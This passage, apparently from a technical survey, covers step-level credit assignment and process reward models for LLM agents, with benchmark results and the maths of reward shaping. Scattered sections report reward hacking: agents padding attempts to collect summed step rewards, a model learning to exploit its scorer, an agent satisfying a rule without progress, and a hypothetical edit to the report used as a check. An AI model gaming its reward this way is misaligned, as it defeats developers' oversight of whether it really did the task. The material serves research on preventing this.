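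On seven question-answering datasets, a seven-billion-parameter FactAgent gave exactly the right answer to 51.2% of questions, compared with 48.0% for the strongest rival and 47.7% for GiGPO. Without the step rewards, FactAgent fell to 40.5%. That drop probably overstates what step rewards would add to other agents, because Search-R1, which trains on outcomes alone, scored 43.2%. Writing down facts therefore seems to have hurt FactAgent when it wasn't rewarded for doing it well. In a separate test, outcome training did not clearly raise the share of relevant facts that the agent recorded. Removing the credit shared with the search also lowered FactAgent's score, to 45.4%.

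Utility measures a fact's association with success, not its effect on success, so a trivial fact from the same page as a crucial one will appear in the same successful attempts and earn the same credit. Even an important fact can have a weak or negative association with success. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) shows that the link between finding evidence and succeeding shrinks, or even reverses, when the model can guess the answer from memory or ignores the evidence it has found. FactAgent gives no reward for an answer if the agent has recorded nothing, but an agent could still record an irrelevant fact and guess. Grouping errors also reduce accuracy, which fell to 48.9% when the trainer merged only identical facts.

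### Reading the advantage from a trained model

The cheapest route uses training that has already happened. Many developers train a model to earn reward while staying close to a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. In theory, the best policy for this objective starts from the reference model's probabilities and raises or lowers each according to the advantage:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(A^*(s,a)/\beta\big) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

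Here $\beta$ is the strength of the pull toward the reference model, and $A^*$ accounts for both that pull and the reward. Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that the formula also holds when the environment responds unpredictably, as it does for agents. They call the resulting quantity the progress advantage. Computing it requires a trajectory and the two models, but no labels or rollouts. If training doubled a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the token's score is $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. Averaging is one way to combine the token scores into a score for the step.

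The model's confidence alone can undervalue correct steps, and the ratio corrects for this. In one example, an agent rightly refused to cancel a flight reservation. Its tool calls were correct, but the trained model assigned their text low probabilities, perhaps because such text is rarer than ordinary sentences. The reference model assigned the same text even lower probabilities, so the progress advantage was positive.

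Oh and colleagues used the scores to pick one of eight attempts at each task on four agent benchmarks. For a nine-billion-parameter model, the chosen attempts succeeded 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 54.7% for a random choice and 54.9% for a trained process reward model with 14 billion parameters. A perfect choice would have reached 67.5%. They also tested whether the scores could separate successful from failed customer-service attempts. Across four agents, the probability that a random success outscored a random failure ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 on airline tasks and from 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to judge the same retail attempts, did clearly better for three of the four agents.

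The formula assumes that training reached the best possible policy and that the scorer has the true reference model. Developers rarely release the intermediate versions of their models, so Oh and colleagues usually had to use the base model instead. To measure the effect, they trained a small model on a box-pushing puzzle, where they knew the true reference. Scores computed with the true reference picked a successful attempt for every puzzle, while scores computed with the base model improved on a random choice by only 4.1 points. The results also depend on the method used to combine the token scores, and the best method differed between tasks. Oh and colleagues chose the method separately for each task in their main results, though they report that one fixed method still beat the baselines.

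These experiments use the progress advantage to select and monitor attempts, not to train agents. Training the same model on it would mostly push it further in the direction it had already moved. The scores also depend on what the original training rewarded. If attempts with unsupported assumptions like the one at step 3 had earned as much reward as careful ones, training would not have tended to lower the probability of such assumptions, and the ratio would not reveal them.

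## Judging steps with language models and written rubrics

A judge that reads the agent's work can flag the assumption at step 3 even if it never affected a result. The judge is usually a language model, and its verdict depends on what the developer shows it and how the developer words the question.

### What a judge reads and returns

A judge needs the task, the history so far and the step itself. Without the history, a judge of step 3 couldn't tell that the agent had already seen the status column. Most developers also give the judge written criteria, and some include what happened after the step, up to the final result.

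The judge can return a label, a probability or a critique. A label such as "good" or "bad" is easy to use but doesn't show how confident the judge is. A developer can recover that confidence from the model's token probabilities. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2 as its next word, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A critique can include details such as a missing check, but a training algorithm can't use text as a reward, so the developer has to ask for a number as well or give the critique back to the agent to act on.

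A capable language model can act as a judge without further training if it is given suitable instructions. Developers train a dedicated judge when they want a smaller, cheaper model that matches the verdicts of people or a larger model.

### A short rubric for the March case

| Item | Applies when a step | What settles it | Verdict on step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons carefully | Contains reasoning | The judge's impression | Depends on the judge |
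| Inspects the data before excluding it | Dismisses or filters out some records | An earlier query about those records | No |
| Queries only the orders the company asked about | Runs a query | The filter in the code | Does not apply |
| Compares the figure with another source | Reports an answer | An earlier look at that source | Does not apply |

A judge could answer yes to the first item because the agent noticed a possible problem and gave a reason for setting it aside, or no because the reason is a guess. If it answers yes in six readings out of ten, step 3 scores 0.6 on average. But training usually uses a single reading, so the step gets 1 or 0 partly by chance. For the second item, the judge checks two earlier steps for a query that counts the cancelled orders. There isn't one, so the score should be 0 every time.

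The second item still needs careful wording. At step 3 the agent leaves the cancelled orders in its total, so a judge reading the item literally could answer that the agent excluded nothing. The item has to cover decisions that some records don't matter, as well as filters that remove them. At step 5 the agent filters out the cancelled orders without ever having counted them. This is correct because the company asked for completed orders, so the item also needs an exception for exclusions that the task requires.

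### Grading a whole attempt and explaining the grade

Some judges grade the process of a whole attempt rather than each step. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) built one called Agent-RRM in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*. It writes a reasoning trace that analyzes the attempt, then a short critique, then a score between 0 and 1. In the March case, all six steps would share the score, and only the critique could single out step 3.

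To train the eight-billion-parameter Agent-RRM, a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, first judged attempts by several agents. GPT-OSS-120B was instructed to check whether the agent had called tools when it needed them, invented file names or tool results, or left guesses unverified. It was also told never to mention the true answer. Agent-RRM learned to imitate 28,000 of these judgments, then trained with reinforcement learning on another 90,000 examples.

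The experiments compared agents trained on three kinds of feedback. The first was a reward for correct final answers only, and the second added Agent-RRM's score. In the third, the agent also read the critique and tried again, and training used both attempts. No agent received critiques during testing.

| Benchmark | Correct answers only | With the score | With the score and critique |
|---|---|---|---|
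| GAIA, general assistant tasks | 34.0% | 36.9% | 43.7% |
| WebWalkerQA, finding facts on websites | 43.5% | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| xbench, difficult searches | 32.0% | 41.0% | 43.0% |
| Bamboogle, questions in several stages | 61.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 94.5% | 94.1% | 95.1% |

The GAIA test had 103 tasks, so the agent answered three more correctly with the score and another seven with the critique added. The critique may not account for all of the last seven, because the agent also trained on a revised attempt for every first attempt.

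In two of the paper's examples, the agent succeeded on its second attempt, but the critique identified the mistake only in the first. There, the agent had to look up the force of an explosion in Encyclopedia Britannica and name the US nuclear test with the same yield. It guessed 5 megatons from search results and named the wrong test. The critique was that it had never opened the Britannica page. On its second attempt, the agent opened the page, found 15 megatons and gave the right answer. In the other example, the agent had to work out how many hours each of four painters had worked, and it wrongly divided 189 hours by four. The critique covered only a missing print command in its code, but the second attempt was still correct.

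An untrained agent's score on GAIA rose from 21.4% to 25.2% after receiving critiques, but Fan and colleagues report no comparison with an agent that tried again without critiques. The painter example suggests that a second try accounts for some of the gain.

### Criteria for each kind of work

A single set of instructions for every task has to be general, so it ends up with items like "reasons carefully". *SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) instead gives the judge a different rubric for each kind of work.

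1. A language model divides recorded attempts into subgoals and names the main skill that each one requires.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar subgoals, which at first gave 418 groups for mathematics and 472 for tool use.
3. Each group yields a skill prototype, which states when the skill applies, how the work usually goes, what earns each score from 0 to 3, and which traps are common.
4. During training, a small model called the router matches each of the agent's subgoals to a prototype, and a judge, GPT-5-mini, scores the subgoal against it.

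One prototype covers conclusions drawn from upper and lower limits. One of its traps, which earns 2 points out of 3, is showing that a whole number is below 44.75 without adding that it can be at most 44. A prototype for the March case might cover averages over part of a table and list "dismisses a group of records without counting them" as a trap worth 1 point.

Jiang and Ferraro compared SCRIBE with training in which the same judge scored individual steps without prototypes. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, a four-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% before training, 51.7% after training with the plain judge, and 63.3% after training with SCRIBE. Its overall scores on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, were 33.0 before training, 44.6 with the plain judge, and 51.3 with SCRIBE. The contest has 30 problems, so SCRIBE's gain over the plain judge is between three and four problems, averaged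 over eight runs. SCRIBE also scored subgoals, while the plain judge scored smaller steps, so part of the gain may come from scoring larger units.

SCRIBE's router chose the same prototype as the reference annotations 98.6% of the time. Those annotations came from a judge model, and every subgoal in them had a matching prototype. During training, an agent may develop a new approach that matches no prototype, and the judge would then apply a rubric meant for something else. To limit this problem, SCRIBE regroups the accumulated attempts every 1,000 training steps.

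### Rules about what an action changed

If the criteria are precise enough, a program can apply them without a judge. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 15 yes-or-no rules for each of three benchmarks before training began. Five rules detect new evidence, such as the location of a required object; five detect useful operations, such as picking that object up; and five detect invalid actions, such as a command the environment rejects. The program fills in the details from the task and compares the situation before and after each action. If the visible response doesn't show whether a rule is met, the rule has no effect.

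Each category has a fixed budget, which its rules share equally. The reward for a step combines two sums:

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\,F_t + \lambda\,B_t$$

Here $F_t$ adds up the values of the rules the action satisfies, counting invalidity rules as negative. $B_t$ counts only the evidence and operation rules that no earlier action in the attempt had satisfied. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.8. Suppose each category has a budget of 1 and each rule is therefore worth 0.2. The first action to satisfy an evidence rule then earns 0.2, and a later action that satisfies the same rule earns 0.04. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the reward for repetition, but also the penalty for invalid actions, and success on the household game ALFWorld fell from 92.0% to 88.3%.

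The method is meant for the early stage of training, when attempts rarely succeed. In a sample of attempts by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no success. Comparing outcomes provides almost no training signal in such groups. Zhang and colleagues report that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts carried a useful signal, but this overstates the useful share because it includes actions that merely executed successfully.

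On the simulated store WebShop, the trained model succeeded on 78.4% of tasks, compared with 65.0% for GiGPO and 75.5% for GraphGPO, a method that connects attempts into a graph. On ALFWorld, its lead over GraphGPO was 0.3 points, well within the variation between training runs. Across seven sets of search questions, a three-billion-parameter model averaged 45.4%, compared with 43.5% for the best competing method.

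These rules could not judge step 3 of the March case, because the assumption changes nothing in the environment. The query at step 4 might earn credit as a valid operation. A rule could check whether the query filters on order status, since the task mentions completed orders, but the model that writes the rules would have to include that check in advance.

### One question about every step

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, reduce the rubric to a single question: did the step make progress toward the task, given everything earlier in the log? Their method, DM-PRM, judges each step with Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers batches of yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They did not train it on step labels. For ALFWorld, the question also specifies what counts as progress, such as searching a new place or picking up an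 object the task requires, and what doesn't, such as repeating an earlier step.

The answers separate good steps from bad ones even when every attempt in a group fails. In one such group, an agent scored high for opening the fridge and taking a potato, and near zero for actions that had no effect. In the first round of training, going to a new place scored 0.48 on average, returning to one already visited scored 0.14, and actions without effect scored 0.06.

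Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, with and without these scores. The scores raised its success rate from 63.7% to 92.9% in ALFWorld rooms that it had not seen in training, and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. Adding the scores to GiGPO, which already compares individual steps, produced smaller gains, from 86.6% to 93.5% in the unseen rooms and from 66.1% to 69.6% on WebShop.

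On WebShop, training with accurate step scores at first led the agent to search more and buy less. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average while searches scored 0.46. Training compared every step with the average of all steps, which favored searches over purchases. In a trial run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 attempts in three rounds. Comparing each purchase only with other purchases solved the problem.

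A simple rule did much worse than the question. It gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier result, and 0 to everything else. After 60 rounds, the agent trained on it succeeded in 11.4% of the familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% with DM-PRM, in one run of each. The agent had learned to look around and examine things, which satisfied the rule without helping the task. TRCA also relies on rules, but it credits an action only if the action reveals or accomplishes something that the task requires.

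DM-PRM's log contains the agent's actions and the replies, but not the agent's reasoning, so in the March case the model could judge the query at step 4 but not the assumption behind it. In the household game, the log also keeps only the first 400 characters of each reply. If the same limit applied in the March case, a long description of the orders table could lose the status column, and the model would have little basis for faulting the query.

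### A judge that trains only on outcomes

Labels for steps are expensive, but the outcome of an attempt is often known. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge trained only on outcomes also gets better at checking steps. In the paper's method, TIPS, the judge reads an attempt, writes out its thoughts, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. It earns 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, so the step labels don't affect the reward.

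Checking the steps is often the best way to predict the outcome, so training that rewards good predictions also tends to reinforce careful checking. The paper derives a lower bound on how much the judge's thought must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the thought $Z$ carries about the correct step labels $Y$. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $D$ when the judge has only its first reading $R$ and hasn't started to think. $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty about whether the judge is wrong, given its error rate $P_e$, and $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the judge also had all the correct step labels.

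Suppose success and failure are equally likely before the judge thinks, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the trained judge is wrong about the outcome 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step label is known. In mathematics, this term is close to zero because the step labels nearly determine whether the answer is right, so the thought must carry at least roughly 0.53 bits of information about the steps. An agent's task can fail even though no step was clearly wrong, and it can succeed after a mistake, as in the March case. If the odds of success were still 80 to 20 with every label known, the last term would be 0.72 bits, and the bound would fall below zero and guarantee nothing. Even a high bound applies only to the judge's thought, so the labels it writes afterward may still be wrong.

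After training on 3,200 attempts, a judge with four billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which measures how well a judge finds the first error in a mathematical solution. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3 with instructions alone. On AgentProcessBench, a similar test for agents, the four-billion-parameter judge improved only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An eight-billion-parameter judge gained 17.2 points on one group of AgentProcessBench tasks and lost 3.2 on another.

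Training on outcomes can also make step checking worse. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, outcome predictions improved quickly, but the ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error. Writing out thoughts before giving labels was also essential. A judge that did so gained 13.9 points on ProcessBench, while the same model gained 0.7 when it gave only labels.

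Training made the four-billion-parameter judge more accurate at finding errors but only slightly better at choosing answers. When it picked one of eight solutions to each mathematics problem, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 73.3%. The experiments did not use the judge to train an agent.

### Who writes the criteria

Experts in the work are the obvious people to write the criteria. An accountant would probably think of refunds and duplicate orders as well as cancellations. Zhang and colleagues cite AdvancedIF, which trains models to follow instructions, as an example of using expert rubrics. But experts are expensive, and in research on agents the developers often write the criteria themselves. For the shopping version of DM-PRM, its developers tested four wordings on scripted attempts whose right and wrong steps they already knew, and used the results to choose among the wordings. The wording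 may also affect training. The success rate in unseen rooms was 82.9% with the original household question and 77.1% with a different version, though each figure comes from a single run.

A language model can write criteria for a new environment in one request from a description of the available actions and replies, as one did for TRCA. That model had no access to successful attempts or correct answers, so its criteria could not simply reward copying a known solution. But the model could not learn from a description of the interface that a particular company's monthly report is a reliable check.

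Criteria can also come from past attempts, as in SCRIBE. Real attempts reveal problems that developers might not anticipate, but criteria based on them also depend on how earlier agents worked. If a developer used only successful attempts, a careless habit that seldom caused failure could look like part of the correct method. In the March case, successful attempts might suggest that checking the report at the end is enough. SCRIBE's instructions for tool use also cover attempts that fail partway, so the prototypes can include what went wrong.

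### When items conflict

Adding up the item scores is simple, but high scores on some items can cancel out a serious fault. If the March agent copies customer records into a public spreadsheet and gets +0.2 for new evidence and -0.2 for the exposure, the step scores zero, the same as a step that did neither. TRCA's budgets keep a category with many rules from outweighing the others, but they don't prevent this kind of cancellation.

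An alternative is to let some items limit the score. In SCRIBE, an answer that falls into a trap cannot earn full marks. The rubric by Kim and colleagues for search agents is stricter, because a single unsupported claim makes a step bad. This treatment suits rules against harm but would be too severe for small faults such as an unnecessary query.

Items can also depend on one another. For example, agreement with the monthly report should earn no credit if the agent has edited the report. GEAR, another method that Zhang and colleagues describe, gives a step credit for an item only if the item's prerequisites are met. Agent-RRM and DM-PRM avoid explicit weights by asking the judge for one overall verdict, which leaves the trade-off to the judge. A developer who disagrees with it can only change the wording and try again.

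### What judging costs

Scoring with DM-PRM cost $0.039 per thousand steps, or about a tenth of a cent per attempt. A full training run on ALFWorld covered 19,200 attempts and cost just under $20 to score. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time, and the runs were still shorter than those with GRPO alone because the agents finished their tasks in fewer steps.

Fan and colleagues compared the cost and speed of Jev and Claude Sonnet 5 on four benchmarks for finding errors. Claude cost $10.70 to $27.20 per thousand attempts and usually took 7 to 10 seconds for each. Jev cost $0.06 to $0.73 per thousand and took about 0.3 seconds for each. At Claude's prices, a run of 19,200 attempts would cost roughly $200 to $520 if the attempts were of similar length. The comparison doesn't cover accuracy, so it doesn't show whether Jev's verdicts are as good as Claude's.

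Judges that think before judging also use more computation. The four-billion-parameter TIPS judge that gained 13.9 points wrote about 1,830 tokens per attempt, compared with 48 for the version that wrote only labels. TRCA, by contrast, makes only three requests to a language model in total, one for each benchmark.

For long attempts, the computation needed for judging depends mainly on how often the judge rereads the history. A 64-turn software repair takes about 131,000 tokens to read once. A judge that scored each turn in a separate request, rereading the history each time, would read about 4.3 million tokens unless the software reused earlier computation. DM-PRM avoids most of this rereading by asking up to 24 questions in one request. The drawback is that the judge can see later steps while scoring earlier ones.

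### Showing the judge the final result

The last line of DM-PRM's log shows whether the attempt succeeded. Knowing this can help a judge find the decisive step, for instance when it isn't obvious which of several similar products the customer wanted. It can also bias the judge toward approving every step in a successful attempt and blaming sensible steps in a failed one.

On ALFWorld, this bias appears to be small. The kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores, while the outcome explained 7%. Actions without effect scored equally low in successful and failed attempts. However, the analysis covers only the first 25 rounds of one run, and Fan and colleagues did not compare the scores with those of a judge that never saw the outcome.

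The shopping question makes the outcome part of the criterion, because the judge must conclude from a correct purchase that the agent opened the right product and selected the right options. That inference is safe in a store where the program can identify the matching product. In the March case, the same reasoning would encourage a judge to overlook the assumption at step 3 because the final average was correct. Such a judge might also approve an edit to the monthly report if the edit had earned the reward.

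The outcome can also influence scores after the judge has finished. SCRIBE adjusts its scores according to how often attempts with each score succeed. If subgoals that score 2 lead to success about as often as those that score 3, SCRIBE raises the lower score. This corrects a judge that is too strict about harmless slips. But if the March agent always catches its careless assumptions before it answers, the adjustment will also remove the penalty the rubric was written to impose for them.

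## Turning step scores into a training update

Once a step has a score, the trainer has to convert it into the factor $\Psi$ that multiplies the action's gradient. For a group of $G$ attempts at one task, the policy-gradient update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\Psi_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

where $i$ numbers the attempts and $t$ the steps. A score can only change the strength of the push and whether it is for or against the action.

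### What one number does to a probability

GRPO uses the same $\Psi$ for every token of an attempt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, defines this shared advantage as

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the outcome reward of attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. If four of eight attempts at the March case succeed, the mean is 0.5. Before the division, every step of a successful attempt receives +0.5, including the assumption at step 3. The step-level estimate based on later success gives that assumption −0.40.

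Suppose the choice at step 3 depended on two adjustable numbers, one for making the assumption and one for counting the cancelled orders, and the agent made the assumption one time in three. With an exaggerated learning rate of 1, a single update with +0.5 would raise that probability from 33% to 49%, while an update with −0.40 would lower it to 23%. Real learning rates are often around one millionth, so training needs many updates.

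Over many attempts, the shared advantage also discourages the assumption. Four in five attempts that contain the assumption fail, so its average advantage is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.3.

GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. With $\rho$ for the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability at the time of the rollout, the trainer maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

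where clip keeps the ratio within the given limits. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%. A large step score therefore can't make the agent adopt a habit in one go.

### A step's own score, or everything that follows

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for step rewards. A process reward model scores each step, the trainer normalizes the scores, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores $\tilde r$ from its own step onward:

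$$\hat A_{i,t} = \sum_{j \ge t} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

Adding up later scores makes sense for rewards, because an action may be good only for what it leads to. When the scores are already advantages, however, the sum can encourage a step whose own score is negative. In the March attempt, the scores from step 3 onward are −0.40, 0, +0.70 and +0.10, which add up to +0.40, so training would encourage the assumption made at step 3 despite its score of −0.40.

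The sum is still correct on average. It equals the outcome minus the chance of success before step 3, which is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 in a successful attempt and −0.6 in a failed one. Since one in five attempts with the assumption succeeds, the average is −0.40. But the sum also depends on luck in the later steps, which step-level credit was supposed to remove. The parameter $\lambda$ from temporal-difference learning sets a compromise between the step's own score and the full sum. In this attempt, the assumption gets −0.40 when $\lambda$ is 0, +0.40 when it is 1, and +0.32 at the common setting of 0.95.

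### One number for a whole attempt

Some methods combine the step scores into a single reward for the attempt. The table applies four rules to the March attempt and to two invented alternatives, in which the agent counts the cancelled orders at step 3.

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the assumption, then corrects it | 0, +0.10, −0.40, 0, +0.70, +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.08 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
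| Counts the cancelled orders | 0, +0.10, +0.20, 0, +0.10, +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.08 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Counts them, and makes six pointless lookups | The same, with six extra zeros | +0.50 | +0.04 | 0 | +0.10 |

Only the minimum separates the careless attempt from the careful one. The sum is the same for both, because each began with a 0.5 chance of success and succeeded. When the scores are changes in that chance, their sum adds no information beyond the outcome. The average has the same problem and is also lower for long attempts. The last score reflects only how the agent reported its answer. If the scorer instead returned the chance of success after each step, the last score would be 1 in every row, which is the outcome itself.

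Some trainers score each step between 0 and 1 and multiply the scores to get the reward for the whole attempt. Six steps at 0.9 then give 0.53 and twelve give 0.28, so a longer attempt gets less reward even if its steps are just as good.

### Why adding up positive scores pays for extra steps

The pointless lookups leave the sum unchanged because each has an advantage of zero. Most step scorers are more generous and give a positive score to any acceptable step. Let an attempt have scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and suppose the agent inserts one more acceptable step, with score $c > 0$, without affecting the others. The new sum minus the old one is

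$$\Big(c + \sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j\Big) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j \;=\; c \;>\; 0$$

and $k$ such steps add $kc$. An agent that maximizes the sum should therefore keep going until it reaches the limit on steps.

Suppose each acceptable step earns 0.9 and a correct answer earns 1. A successful attempt of six steps earns 6.4, while a failed attempt of twelve earns 10.8. Subtracting the average of the two totals doesn't help, because the failure is 2.2 above it and the success 2.2 below. Discounting later rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step caps the total step reward at $c/(1-\gamma)$, where $c$ is the reward for each step. But with $c = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.95$ the cap is 18, far more than the 1 earned for a correct answer.

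*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) identifies this kind of addition as the main reason models learn to exploit step scorers. In one of its examples, a mathematics solution has three planning steps followed by six solving steps, some of them wrong. Adding up the scores gave the first planning step an advantage of +2.54 and the first wrong step an advantage of −1.07. An update based on these numbers makes planning more likely and solving less likely, even though the individual step scores were reasonable.

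### Letting the worst step decide

Their remedy is to maximize the expected value of the lowest score, $\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$. If $w$ is the worst step, the return of step $t$ becomes

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

An extra step can lower the minimum but can't raise it, so padding an attempt no longer increases its return. The return also stays within the range of a single score, however long the attempt is.

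Cheng and colleagues implement this without changing the rest of the training code. Before the usual addition, they multiply each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

The smaller $T$ is, the closer this comes to keeping only the worst score. At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, the March scores become −0.38 for step 3 and less than 0.001 for every other step. Adding up these scores from each step onward gives about −0.38 for steps 1, 2 and 3 and almost zero for steps 4, 5 and 6.

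The trainer then subtracts a baseline, whose form also affects what the model learns. Cheng and colleagues first subtracted the group's average step score at every step. This subtracted more in total from attempts with more steps, so the model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step. They now compute the baseline per token, using the maximum length instead of each attempt's own length.

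Training a seven-billion-parameter model on the sum of its step scores collapsed after 25 updates. By 80 updates, the model's average across five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to around 30%. Training on the minimum step score stayed stable for more than 200 updates, although the model eventually learned to exploit the scorer.

| Reward, with the minimum rule for step scores | Average accuracy |
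|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Correct answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores only | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training with step scores matched the accuracy of training on answers with about 30% as many updates. The 5-point lead in the last row comes almost entirely from one contest, AMC 2023, where the model solved nine more of the 40 problems than the one trained on answers alone. The combination also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other models, and that contest contributed much less to those leads. All the averages come from the best saved version of each model, which raises every method's scores somewhat.

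Using the minimum step score suits mathematics better than it suits agents. Cheng and colleagues argue that the steps before the worst one deserve blame because they led the model to write it, and that the steps after it contribute nothing. In the March case, this rule penalizes the sensible inspection at step 2 as much as the assumption, and gives no credit to the check at step 5 that rescued the attempt.

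### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A trainer can also keep the addition and choose step rewards that cancel out. The key result is a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Let $\Phi$, called the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. At every step, the trainer adds to the ordinary reward

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

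where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the task. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, the best policies with the added reward are exactly the best policies without it.

The proof for attempts of finite length is short. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards of an attempt that runs from $s_0$ to $s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) \;=\; \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

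Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The potential at the end is zero, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. No action can change the starting state, so every policy's expected return from that state shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same. The same argument works from any later state, so the best action there stays the best.

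The requirement that the potential be zero where an episode ends is easy to overlook. In Grześ's counterexample, an agent can finish in one of two states. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, the added reward makes the agent prefer the first state. Setting both potentials to zero makes it prefer the second again.

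For a language-model agent, the state includes the whole history of the attempt. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for potentials that depend on that history. The discounts must still match, and the potential must still be zero at the end.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate. A poor one may slow learning, but the best policy is still the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other added reward may change the best policy unless the trainer knows something more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless too.)

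The proof also implies that the added reward lowers the action value and the state value by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The advantage is the difference between them, so it doesn't change. Klassen (2016) notes in a lecture that these identities hold for every policy, not just the best one. The added reward therefore wouldn't help a trainer who knew the exact advantages, but it gives an agent with noisy estimates useful feedback earlier. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for some algorithms that keep a running estimate of each action's value, the added reward has the same effect on learning as using the potential to set the starting estimates.

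### The March advantages as changes in potential

Let the potential be the state value, meaning the chance of success from each point, with no discount ($\gamma = 1$). The potential must be zero once the attempt is over, because the environment has already given any reward and no more will follow.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Outcome reward | Total reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
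| 1. Lists the tables | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Inspects the orders table | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 3. Assumes cancelled orders don't matter | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 4. Averages all orders | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Checks the report and recomputes | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.70 |
| 6. Reports the corrected average | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | +0.10 |

The last column matches the advantages given earlier for this attempt. It adds up to +0.50, the outcome minus the potential at the start, which is also the value GRPO assigns to every step. Failed attempts from the same start would each add up to −0.50, and padding them with extra steps would not change that total.

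In practice the state value changes as the policy improves, and sources differ on how this affects the guarantee. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the trainer updates the potential together with the policy. The two positions are compatible if the trainer scores each attempt with a single frozen version of the scorer, because the potentials within that attempt then still cancel. If an old version put the potential after step 3 at 0.20 and a new version put the same state at 0.35 before step 4, the attempt would lose 0.15 just because the scorer changed.

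### Step rewards without the guarantee

Even methods built on this theorem usually satisfy it only approximately. *TACO* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, rewards the change in an estimate of success. Because the estimate is approximate and GRPO later rescales the rewards, the paper treats the theorem as an argument for the design, not a guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) doesn't have access to the true state value, so it uses the theorem as a model of good step credit, with a sharp drop at the first error and nothing after it.

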